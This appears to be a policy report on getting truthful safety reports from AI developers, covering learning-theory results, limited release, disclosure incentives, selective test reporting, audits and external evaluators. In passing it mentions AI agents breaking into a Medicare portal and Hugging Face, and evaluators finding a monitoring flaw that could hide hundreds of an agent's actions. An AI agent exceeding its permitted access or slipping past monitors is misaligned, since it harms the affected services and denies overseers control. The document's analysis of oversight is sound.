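Amin and colleagues propose a simple method for selling to a buyer whose value never changes. The seller starts at the highest possible price, lowers it slightly after each refusal and keeps it after each acceptance. With 10,000 rounds, each cut is about 1%. A buyer that refuses goes without the advertisement now and gains only a slightly lower price later, so an impatient buyer soon accepts. The strategic regret grows no faster than *T*γ × √*T*.

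The guarantee is of little practical use to a regulator. For a buyer with a horizon of 10 and a value of half the maximum price, it limits the seller's regret over 10,000 rounds to about 41% of the revenue from an honest buyer, and over a million rounds to about 4%. A developer that reports every quarter would take 2,500 years to complete 10,000 rounds.

A second result is that, whatever method the seller uses, the seller's regret is at least *T*γ ÷ 12 against some buyer. A perfectly patient buyer cares about all rounds equally, so its horizon *T*γ equals *T*, and the seller loses at least one-twelfth of the maximum price per round on average, however long they trade. Such a buyer will accept almost any loss now if it lowers enough later prices. The seller then does no better by remembering the buyer's answers than by repeating a method designed for a single sale.

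The seller could still quickly get a good estimate of the buyer's value by choosing prices at random and never adjusting them, because the buyer would then have no reason to lie. But the seller could not profit from the estimate without giving the buyer a reason to mislead it. Similarly, a regulator that promises never to act on reports can learn from them, but it cannot use what it learns without giving developers a reason to mislead it.

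Buyers also behave this way in practice. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found that bidders in search advertising auctions bid strategically, which reduced the seller's revenue. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) surveys other ways bidders can manipulate a seller who learns from them.

### Reacting slowly

A seller can learn more from an impatient buyer by responding more slowly. When the buyer's value varies from round to round, Amin and colleagues divide the sale into phases. In each phase the seller first tries every price many times, then keeps the most profitable one until the phase ends. Once the price is fixed, the buyer's answers don't affect later prices, so it answers honestly. During the trials it could lie to get a lower price later, but only by giving up many good purchases first.

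*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea to any situation in which one side sets a policy and the other reacts to it. Its examples include a tax authority deciding when to audit and a defender spreading guards over possible targets. A third party between the two sides withholds each of the informed party's actions from the policymaker for *D* rounds. If the most anyone can gain in a round is 1, all gains from *D* rounds ahead onward are worth at most γ^*D* ÷ (1 − γ) today, so the informed party will never give up more than this to mislead the policymaker.

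The necessary delay depends heavily on the developer's patience. To bring the largest worthwhile sacrifice below 0.1, a policymaker would have to wait five rounds if the developer's γ is 0.5, and 44 rounds if it is 0.9. With quarterly reports, 44 rounds would take 11 years, and no regulator could ignore a serious danger for that long.

A delay of three rounds was enough in the running example because the developer also faced audits and fines for lying. The method of Haghtalab and colleagues needs no penalties, but it works only if deception brings an immediate loss. A buyer that refuses a fair price goes without the advertisement, whereas a developer loses nothing by writing "we found no dangerous capability". If nobody checked that statement, even a small, distant loss from honesty would make lying worthwhile, however long the delay. Delay without auditing is therefore better suited to information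 that a regulator gets by watching what developers do, such as which safeguards they choose to pay for, than to developers' claims.

Waiting also slows the policymaker's own learning. The simplest way to handle a delay is to run *D* copies of a learning method in rotation, but this can multiply the regret by *D*. Haghtalab and colleagues usually do better with batches of rounds, where the policymaker decides in advance what to try throughout a batch and looks at the responses only at the end. The table compares the results, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors in the upper limits.

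| Situation | Source | Strategic regret |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's value fixed | Amin and colleagues | At most about *T*γ × √*T* |
| Buyer's value varies | Amin and colleagues | At most about √*T* + *T*γ² |
| Buyer's demand unknown | Haghtalab and colleagues | At most about √*T* + *T*γ |
| Any method, worst case | Amin and colleagues | At least *T*γ ÷ 12 |

In the third row, patience adds to the regret instead of multiplying it, and only in proportion to the horizon. Haghtalab and colleagues improved on a line of pricing research that includes Drutsa's 2017 work on "horizon-independent" methods, which don't require the seller to know how many rounds there will be. They also cover the case where a policymaker doesn't know how patient the other side is. For pricing and security problems, the policymaker can run several versions of the method with increasingly long delays and combine what it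 learns from them.

A regulator could imitate batching by reviewing routine reports together once a year and changing its requirements only then. Each report would have less immediate effect on how the regulator treats the developer that wrote it. Urgent incidents would need a separate channel, and developers would expect a quick response to anything they sent through it. All these results also assume that the policymaker announces its method and sticks to it, so the annual review would not really delay anything if the regulator could open reports early whenever it was worried.

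### Limited release as a source of information

A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by learning from what a model does instead of what its developer says. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) cites it as an example of a company limiting access to learn about risks before a wider release. Financial regulators have used the same approach since 2015, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced "regulatory sandboxes," in which companies try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have followed, and the EU's AI Act also provides for sandboxes.

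Guerreiro and colleagues analyze limited release in a two-period model. A developer has built an AI system whose harm to society is uncertain. In the first period, it can release the system to everyone or to a limited number of users. A limited release may produce public information about the harm, and more users make this more likely. In the second period, the developer releases the system fully or withdraws it. Without intervention, the developer releases too much, because most of the harm falls on other people and because it expects less harm than society does.

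Economists usually propose taxing the harm. If the developer and society agree about the risks, a tax equal to the actual damage leads the developer to make the right decisions. But suppose a system is worth 10 to its users, society expects it to do 15 of damage, and the developer expects only 5. The developer expects to gain 5 after paying the tax, so it releases a system that society expects to do more harm than good. The tax has no effect on a developer that expects no damage.

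The regulator could instead tax the developer in advance, based on the regulator's own estimate of the damage. But to get the right decisions about both testing and release, it would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs. An optimistic developer should pay more, because it underestimates its own share of the harm and overestimates how often a test will lead to a profitable release. The regulator can't observe these beliefs, and if it asks, developers will pretend to be pessimists to get a lower tax. This is the reverse of the running example, in which a dangerous developer pretends to be safe, because the lie a developer prefers depends on how the regulator uses the answer.

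The policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend doesn't require the regulator to ask.

1. If the expected benefits exceed the expected harm, the regulator permits full release. If not, it allows a test and sets the maximum number of users.
2. After the test, it uses the results to permit full release or order the developer to withdraw the system.

The best size for the test depends on how much the information is worth compared with the harm the test may do. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people could use the system, a test on 100,000 would certainly be informative, and the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of testers. If the ratio of the value of the information to the expected harm per tester is 0.1, the best test has 25,000 people and a 50% chance of learning something. A developer that put the ratio at 0.16 would want 64,000 testers, but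 the regulator caps the test below that, so the developer tests on exactly as many people as the cap allows.

In this model, the policy achieves the best possible outcome for society even if the regulator cannot commit in advance to what it will do. In the second period, the regulator does what seems best given the results. Acting fully on them doesn't discourage disclosure, because the information doesn't come from the developer's report. The policy, unlike a tax on actual damage, also works when developers cannot pay for all the damage they cause.

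### What the model leaves out

Guerreiro and colleagues assume that neither side knows the true harm and that they honestly disagree about it. They say the test is not meant to separate different types of developer or extract what a developer is hiding. They think taxes on actual harm can work well if a developer has much better information and disagreement is small. A company that already knows its model is dangerous is therefore outside their main case. It might choose undemanding testers or fail to pass on bad results. A limited release helps against such a company only if the company cannot filter the results before they reach the regulator.

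They also assume that the developer can reverse the first release. A company can switch off access to a model on its own servers, but it can't recall a model whose weights anyone can download. When a release is irreversible, a test has no value in their analysis, because nobody can act on what it reveals. The regulator then has to permit or forbid the release based on what it already expects.

Another assumption is that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, so a release to 1% of the public does 1% of the damage. That may be reasonable for misinformation but not for help with a pathogen, where a single malicious tester could cause a disaster. A small group of vetted testers would be safer but would reveal less about how criminals would use the model.

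The strength of the conclusion depends on what the developer can choose. In a version of the paper last revised in September 2024, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) also let the developer decide how novel its system would be. Testing and approval no longer guaranteed the best result, because the developer might build something too risky or too cautious. Another early version, by Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo (2023), found that mandatory testing came close to the best result if developers were also liable for harm. The 2026 paper doesn't address this problem because it starts with a finished system.

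### Comparing a test with a promise

The running example can show when a limited release is better than a promise of leniency. Suppose a danger lasts indefinitely, and in the first round the regulator allows each developer to serve only a tenth of its users. Each developer then loses 9 in business, and a dangerous model also does harm of 3. The expected first-round loss is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 9 = 9.6. If the test always reveals the danger, the regulator has full information from then on and loses 2 a round, which adds 18 to the expected loss.

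| Policy for a lasting danger | Expected loss over all rounds |
|---|---|
| Full information from the start | 20 |
| One round of limited release that always reveals the danger | 27.6 |
| Believed promise to wait three rounds after an admission | 30.8 |
| Believed promise of half-strict treatment | 40 |
| No promise, but a fresh independent audit every round | 41 |
| Light treatment for all, with nothing learned | 60 |

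These totals leave out the cost of running tests and audits. On these totals, a half-strict promise is worth very little when the danger is lasting and the regulator can run a fresh audit every round. Without a promise, the dangerous developer lies, but the audits eventually catch it. A promise is clearly worthwhile only if it lets the regulator act on admissions almost as fully as is possible without giving the developer a reason to lie.

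Limited release does well in the example because the example assumes a perfect test. The test has to reveal about two-thirds of dangers for limited release to do better than the half-strict promise or the repeated audits. If the regulator has no other way to learn anything, a test that reveals just over 10% of dangers is enough. The case for testing is therefore strongest when nobody would believe the regulator's promises and its audits are poor.

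Frequent new models weaken the case for testing, because each one needs a new test. If a new model with its own chance of being dangerous replaced the old one every four rounds, even a perfect test would lead to a loss of 14.5 per model, compared with 13.8 for a half-strict promise that developers believed. A larger danger strengthens the case. If the harm were 300 a round and the model were not replaced, the total loss would be 33 with a perfect test and 100 with strict treatment for all. The figure of 33 assumes that a test with a tenth of the users does only a tenth of the harm.

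### Relaxing control in stages

A regulator could permit a limited release and then several wider ones, giving the developer more freedom each time. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) offers a theoretical reason to relax some controls over time. In Tian's model, a designer decides how much autonomy, tool access or computing power to give an AI agent that has private information. The results apply to the regulation of developers only by analogy, because the agent is the AI system rather than the company that built it, and the designer can commit to the rules it sets.

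In one version of the model, the agent's private characteristics change gradually. The designer restricts the agent partly to limit its information rent. This part of the restriction shrinks by a constant proportion each period, because what the agent knew at the start becomes less informative about its present state. If 90% of a characteristic carries over from one round to the next, this part falls to about 35% of its original size after ten rounds. Restrictions that address the agent's hidden actions need not shrink in the same way, so the best policy may not become steadily less restrictive. Tian also finds that better monitoring gives the designer more options, but that disclosing all the monitoring results is not always best.

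A regulator that followed this reasoning would relax fastest where the private information goes out of date quickly, as it might when a company keeps retraining a model. The dangerous capability in the running example carries over completely from round to round, so the regulator would have no reason to relax without new evidence that the model is safe.

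## Getting the evidence a developer would leave out

A developer can mislead a regulator without making a false statement. It can run a dozen tests and submit the three that went well, or run none and truthfully report that it has found no danger. Fines for lying don't apply in either case, so the regulator has to decide what to conclude from missing evidence.

### Why silence should count as bad news

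Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in each box and may say nothing, but can't lie. A rational buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples could have got a better price by saying "at least three".

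The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose a test grades a model's danger from 1 to 5, with every grade equally likely, and the regulator restricts the model for as many months as the grade it expects. The developer can hand over its complete logs or nothing. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would expect a grade of 3 on average, and developers with a 1 or a 2 would gain by showing their logs. Their departure makes the remaining silence look worse:

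| Grades of the silent developers | Average grade | Who now gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | Grades 1 and 2 |
| 3 to 5 | 4 | Grade 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 4.5 | Grade 4 |
| 5 | 5 | Nobody |

Economists call this process *unravelling*. It ends with the regulator knowing every grade, including the worst one.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a general version for an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, that can conceal data but cannot misreport it. The party discloses everything relevant if the decision-maker acts in its own interest given what it sees. The proof also requires that the decision-maker can detect withholding, which in effect means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

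Under that condition, hard evidence lets the regulator avoid the information rent. In the running example, the regulator could announce strict treatment for any developer that doesn't show complete logs. Safe developers would show theirs, so only dangerous ones would stay silent, and the regulator would want to treat those strictly anyway. Its loss would fall from 6 to 2 without higher fines, payments or promises of leniency. But if developers expect light treatment when they stay silent, a safe one has no reason to show anything. Silence then carries no information, and light treatment is the regulator's best response to it. The regulator's loss can therefore stay at 6 simply because developers expect it to treat silence lightly.

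### When there may be nothing to show

Unravelling stops if the developer might have no evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argues that managers hold back information whose release would not hurt the company's earnings because investors cannot be sure that a silent manager knows anything. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) develops the argument and finds that companies disclose only part of what they know.

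Suppose the regulator knows that half of the developers in the grading example have no logs, but not which ones. Developers with a 4 or a 5 now stay silent, and the average grade among all silent developers is about 3.4. A developer with a 5 therefore gets about 3.4 months of restriction instead of five. Developers without logs also get about 3.4 months, though they deserve three on average.

In the running example, let *u* be the share of developers that have no evidence, whether they are safe or dangerous. Every safe developer with evidence shows it. The probability that a silent developer is dangerous is then:

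0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × *u*)

| Share without evidence (*u*) | Probability that a silent developer is dangerous | Best treatment of silence | Regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | Strict | 2 |
| 0.25 | 50% | Strict | 4 |
| 0.5 | 33% | Either | 6 |
| 0.75 | 25% | Light | 6 |

Once half of developers have no evidence to disclose, the regulator is no better off than if none of them had any. This is a realistic worry with AI because developers sometimes lack the facts. OpenAI took 54 days to discover its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, so a regulator that heard nothing in that time would have been wrong to infer that OpenAI was hiding it. But a developer that is hiding something can also claim not to know.

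Uncertainty about the number of tests causes a similar problem. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the results, and finds that the seller reports the most favorable ones. A buyer who knows how many results exist can allow for this selection. Milgrom suggests studying the case where the buyer can't verify how much data the seller has, but leaves it open.

The value of clean test results depends heavily on how many tests the developer ran. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and that a dangerous model looks harmless in half of its test runs while a safe model looks harmless in all of them. If the developer ran three tests and all were clean, the probability of danger falls to 3%. If it ran 20 tests and submitted only three clean ones, the probability stays at about 20%, because almost any dangerous model would produce at least three clean runs out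 of 20.

### How people read silence

Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested unravelling in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either show it to a receiver or leave the message blank, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high guess. In theory, only a sender with a 1 has any reason to leave the message blank.

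Senders showed high numbers and often hid low ones. Hiding them helped senders because many receivers guessed too high when they saw a blank message. Receivers were less gullible when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

Regulators have more expertise and time than these participants, but they seldom get that kind of feedback. They learn what a thin safety report left out only if an accident, a lawsuit or a whistleblower reveals it. Trusting developers too much also leads to worse decisions. If a quarter of developers lack evidence, a developer that stays silent has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A regulator that ignored the developer's motives and kept its original estimate of 20% would choose light treatment and lose 6 instead of 4.

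### Choosing when to speak

When reporting is repeated, a developer chooses when to disclose as well as what to disclose. It may hold back a mediocre test result in the hope of getting a better one to publish instead. Viral Acharya, Peter DeMarzo and Ilan Kremer showed in 2011 that public bad news about an industry can prompt companies to stop waiting. Investors think less of companies that have said nothing, so a company with moderately bad news of its own may do better to reveal it at once. Announcements of bad news therefore tend to come in clusters. By the same logic, a burst of incident reports after one laboratory's public failure may show only that silence has become more damaging, and regulators shouldn't take it as proof of lasting candor.

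Repetition also helps the regulator, because a developer's claim to have no evidence becomes less believable with each round. Suppose that no developer has usable test results at the start, and that each developer still without results has a 40% chance of getting them in any round. Safe developers disclose their results immediately. The probability that a still-silent developer is dangerous is 29% after one round, 41% after two and 54% after three. The regulator should therefore accept silence in the first round and become strict in the second, when the probability passes one-third.

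A developer that replaces its models often could claim every time that its tests are unfinished. If dangers carry over from one model to the next, the regulator should count how often the developer has failed to produce evidence across all its models, rather than start again at 29% with each release. A fixed reporting date also helps, because it stops the developer from choosing when to disclose.

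### The reason not to look

Requiring developers to disclose every result they have can leave them with fewer results. Steven Shavell made this argument about sellers in 1994, and he and Mitchell Polinsky extended it to product risks in 2012. In their analysis, mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once a firm has the information. But firms look for more information when disclosure is voluntary, because they can keep quiet about anything unfavorable. Voluntary disclosure can therefore be better for society overall. The choice between the rules makes no difference under strict liability, because a firm that pays for all the harm it causes gains nothing by hiding the risk.

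Suppose the developer in the running example doesn't yet know whether its model is dangerous. A test costs 0.5. If the model is dangerous, finding out is worth 4 to the developer, because it can then prevent accidents that would hurt its own business.

- If it may keep the result to itself, testing is worth 0.2 × 4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so it tests.
- If it must report a dangerous result and then faces strict treatment, testing is worth 0.2 × (4 − 10) − 0.5 = −1.7, so it doesn't.

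The regulator could threaten to treat every untested model strictly. But if no developer tests, the regulator's best policy is still to treat all models lightly, so developers can ignore the threat. The threat becomes believable if the possible harm is 300 instead of 30.

### Who should investigate

*Regulation and responsible innovation*, by Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, studies this problem in a model where the firm and the regulator can both investigate. They point out that investigating harm uses resources a firm could put into its product. Their example is OpenAI's former team on long-term risks, which the company promised 20% of its computing power and later disbanded without having delivered it.

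1. The firm divides its resources between developing a product and investigating the harm it might do. More investigation makes it likelier that the harm becomes publicly known, but less likely that the product succeeds.
2. If the product succeeds, it goes on the market. Only then can the regulator act.
3. If the harm is known, the regulator bans the product or allows it in return for a fine. The fine can also stand for safety spending that the regulator imposes.
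4. If the harm is unknown, the regulator can pay for its own investigation, which may fail, or try to ban the product without proof.

Lawmakers set limits in advance on the size of fines, the regulator's spending on investigations and how easily it can ban a product without proof. They need these limits because the regulator weighs harm against the benefit to consumers but ignores the firm's profit, which makes it too cautious. Figueroa and colleagues work out which limits would lead the regulator to the decisions that are best for society. In every case, lawmakers also have to cap its investigation budget.

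| Expected harm | Fines | Bans without proof | Why the firm doesn't investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the benefit to consumers | Any size | Make no difference | It can sell the product anyway, and proof of harm only brings a fine |
| Above that, but below the total benefit including profit | Large enough to make up for harm beyond the consumers' benefit | Forbidden | As above |
| Above the total benefit | The whole profit | Allowed | Proof could avert a ban, but the fine would take everything the firm earned |

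The last column gives the main result. Whenever the limits lead the regulator to make the best decisions, the firm investigates nothing.

Lawmakers can get the firm to investigate only if the expected harm exceeds the benefit to consumers, and only by making the regulator's decisions worse. They must allow bans without proof, so that ignorance is risky for the firm, and keep fines low enough for the firm to profit from ending the uncertainty. The working paper *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) concludes that a regulator should be "lenient" towards a firm that produces proof of harm. This is the leniency towards admissions from the previous section, used here to encourage the firm to investigate.

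Even when lawmakers can do this, it may not be worthwhile. In a numerical example, the total benefit is 2, of which consumers get 1. At an expected harm of 1.49, the firm should ideally spend 40% of its resources on investigation, but distorting the regulator's decisions would do so much damage that the best available rules have the firm spend nothing. At an expected harm of 2.46, the best rules get the firm to spend 46%, close to the ideal 50%, but they also weaken the regulator, whose own investigation succeeds 45% of the time instead of the ideal 64%.

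Competition makes each firm investigate less, because spending resources on safety could make it lose the market. Two firms together can still be more likely than a monopolist to uncover the harm if luck largely decides which one wins. If the better-funded product nearly always wins, both firms might skip investigating entirely.

Applied to AI, the result is strongest for moderate dangers. In the running example, the regulator allows an untested model, so the developer has no regulatory reason to test it. For extreme dangers, the result depends on a fine that takes a firm's whole profit even when the firm proves its product does little harm. Figueroa and colleagues need that fine because their regulator doesn't care about profit and would otherwise investigate too little. The regulator in the running example does count the developer's losses. If the possible harm were 300, it would restrict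 an untested model and allow one that had proved safe. The developer would then have a good reason to test, because testing would save it 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average.

The model also assumes that whatever the firm finds becomes public. Figueroa and colleagues expect that a regulator would be more cautious if firms could hide their findings, but they can't say whether this would make firms investigate more or less. They restrict their analysis to products that firms can't easily modify. An AI developer can often retrain its system or add safeguards once it finds a problem, which gives it a reason to investigate that the firm in the model lacks.

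### What AI developers leave out

The clearest example of selective reporting in AI concerns performance rather than risk. Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper, found that a few companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. It counted 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis.

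If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would on average be about two standard deviations too high. Meta's versions presumably also differed in quality, so some of its gain may have been real. A developer could use the same method to make a model look safe, by running a test for dangerous capabilities many times and submitting the lowest score. There is no comparable count of how often developers run these tests, which they mostly do in private.

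Published documentation also has large gaps. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on how much they disclose about their models. In its December 2025 edition, the average was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. The index had changed some questions and added companies, so the drop doesn't measure a change in behavior alone. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. This range suggests that many omissions are choices, since IBM could answer questions that others left blank.

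Developers describe a model and its tests in a model card or system card. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analyzed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that authors filled in the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact least often. Most of these cards came from small projects. The card for a leading commercial model is usually far longer, so what it leaves out is harder to see.

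A high transparency score doesn't guarantee useful information either. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that the index doesn't make clear what protection each of its questions about training data is meant to provide. They add that outsiders can sometimes test whether a model learned from an item on its developer's list of training data, but showing that the list is complete is much harder, because they would have to know which missing items to test for. A regulator reading a safety report has the same difficulty with tests that the report doesn't mention.

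Companies also report mostly good news about AI to investors. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the tone of 7,440 AI-related notices of important events, which American public companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. It found that 66.6% were positive, 18.4% negative and 15.1% neutral. The notices rarely mentioned safety. Most came from smaller companies using AI, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time. The figures show what companies choose to report when they largely decide for themselves what is important, but they don't prove concealment, because companies may have had more good news than bad.

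When a regulator asks for something specific, a developer can reply that it is a trade secret. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that such claims can hide choices that benefit the company at the public's expense, so officials shouldn't accept them at face value. They write about systems that make decisions about people, such as those that screen job applicants. For these systems, they propose starting with information that reveals little about the design, such as error rates. If this information showed a suspicious pattern, the company would have to explain it or disclose more. The company could also disclose in stages, or only to chosen recipients.

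An AI regulator could begin by asking for the number of test runs and the spread of their results, since a rival would learn little from them about how to build the model. Only a few cleared officials should see material that could help an attacker, such as a transcript with correct instructions for making a pathogen.

### What a regulator can require

**Required tests** prevent developers from claiming that they have no evidence. In the running example, if three-quarters of developers have no evidence, a conclusive required test is worthwhile as long as it costs less than 4 per developer, the full value of the information. Safe developers have to pay for the test too, and it covers only the dangers that officials have thought of. Developers may also train their models to do well on it, or do only the minimum testing. Outside testers, discussed in the next section, can reduce that last problem.

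Requiring developers to register tests before running them addresses selective reporting. The developer would tell the regulator which model it was about to test, how, and how many times. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason. The regulator could then see when a registered test had no reported result, and treat the omission as bad news. But AI developers test constantly while they build a model, and registering every quick check would slow their work and give officials too many entries to review. If registration covered only formal tests, a developer could try a test informally first and register it once it knew that the model would pass. A workable rule might require registration of every test for a listed danger on a model above a certain size, and treat an unregistered trial run as a violation.

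**Reporting all runs** would catch those trial runs if the developer's logs were complete. No official could read every run, but the regulator can avoid the problem Milgrom identified by choosing which results to read. If 10 of 20 runs look alarming and the developer picks three to submit, it will pick clean ones. If the regulator picks three at random, it has about a 90% chance of seeing at least one alarming run. The EU code of practice already asks for random samples of test inputs and outputs, though a sample can't show what was left out of the set it was drawn from.

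A rule that covers all runs can also punish careful developers. Suppose a model does something alarming in 1% of runs. A developer that does 10 runs has about a 10% chance of seeing it, while one that does 500 is almost certain to. If the regulator reacted to any alarming result, developers would learn to run fewer tests. The regulator should instead judge the rate of alarming results, and set a minimum number of runs so that developers can't make a model look safe by barely testing it.

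Developers could be required to give **a reason for each omission**, stating whether they never ran the test, ran it without a clear result, or are withholding the result as a trade secret or for security. SB 53 already requires something similar for material that developers remove from their public reports. A dangerous developer that falsely wrote "not tested" would risk a fine, but in the running example the fine deters false reports only if the audit probability is at least 0.2. That probability may be easier to reach here than for a claim about danger, because computing records and staff can show whether a test took place even when people disagree about what its result meant.

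## Checking reports and spotting false ones

In the running example, an audit finds a lie with probability 0.1. In practice, that probability depends on which reports the regulator checks, what its auditors can see, who pays them and how much developers have learned about the audit methods.

### Random or targeted audits

Suppose a full audit always exposes a false report, but the regulator can audit only one developer in ten each round. If it picks them at random, it catches 10% of lies on average. With fines capped at 50, it has to catch 20% to make honesty the better choice.

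A warning sign could close this gap without more money. Suppose the sign appears in half of all false reports and in one-eighth of the honest reports from safe developers. If every dangerous developer lies, the sign marks 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 20% of developers. If the regulator used all its audits on this group, it could audit half of it and would catch 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of liars. But a developer that discovered the sign and avoided it would then never be audited, so the regulator should keep some audits random.

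| Use of the audits | Chance of catching a liar that doesn't know the sign | Chance of catching a liar that avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 10% | 10% |
| All on marked reports | 25% | 0% |
| Three-quarters on marked reports, the rest random | 21% | 2.5% |

The random audits also show whether the sign still works, because they turn up some of the liars it misses.

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports targeting inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports that the state's pollution regulator doubled its inspections of some factories and assigned the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly better, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. An AI regulator has far fewer companies to watch, so it mainly has to choose which models and claims to check.

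### Documents or direct tests

The easiest check is to read what the developer wrote. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, did this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Such reviewers can show that an argument is weak or that the evidence doesn't support it, but they can't discover a test the document leaves out.

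Earlier drafts can be more informative than the final version. METR's (2025) review of OpenAI's testing of an open model originally described how a paper had changed since an earlier draft. OpenAI considered the drafts confidential and had METR remove the passage. METR said its conclusions stayed the same. A regulator would still want to see such changes, since they can show where a developer softened a finding.

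Direct tests can also uncover problems that even an honest developer wouldn't report, because it doesn't know about them. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its internal agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to code, documents and some technical staff, and found several new flaws, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this.

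Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organizing evaluations around the developer's own safety claims, which evaluators would try to verify or disprove. This gives evaluators a clear target and makes the developer commit to specific claims. A regulator would still need to add claims of its own, because otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny of a danger by claiming nothing about it.

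Direct tests take time, and outsiders often get very little. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* lists pre-release testing periods of about one to two weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch. Outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

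### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Several American proposals would leave the checking to private certifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a system in which the state decides what outcomes it wants and licenses "independent verification organizations" to certify that developers achieve them. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire such organizations. Connecticut has enacted a pilot program with up to five of them, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

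Under these schemes, the developer would typically choose and pay its certifier, so a strict certifier could lose customers. Suppose a certifier earns a fee of 1 a round and expects its client to leave after a bad report. With the running example's discounting, the lost future fees are worth 9 today. If the regulator rechecks one certificate in ten, it would need a penalty of 90 times the fee to make an honest bad report worthwhile for the certifier. The regulator would not need this penalty if the certifier received the same work and fee whatever it found.

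The best evidence on this also comes from Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there, published in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for soot and dust, but independent measurements found that 59% did. For some of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things together, it can't show how much each one mattered. Remeasuring smoke from a chimney is also much easier than establishing whether a model is dangerous.

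AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that misjudged a developer's risk would have to pay for the harm, whereas a certifier would risk only penalties and damage to its reputation. But insurance, like liability, works badly for rare disasters, and insurers have few past losses from which to calculate premiums.

Supporters of private certification reply that governments understand these systems less well than the companies do and can't write rules fast enough. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that a central government regulator is unlikely to adapt in time, and proposes several private bodies competing under government oversight, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Developers that opted in would be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their models. That protection could be extremely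 valuable, which would give developers more reason to look for a lenient certifier.

The shortage of government experts is a good reason to use outside evaluators, but not to let developers choose them. A regulator could charge developers a fee, assign an evaluator to each and have someone repeat part of the work. It would need a few experts to do this well, though far fewer than if it did all the testing itself. Private evaluators are scarce too. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that companies and evaluators have discussed barring people who work inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but make the shortage worse.

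### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's Sam Altman matched the promise, offering "employee-like access". Later that month, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator.

The parties then had to agree on who would control the findings. Reuters' sources said that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their conclusions and what they published, while it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but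 not to approve whole reports.

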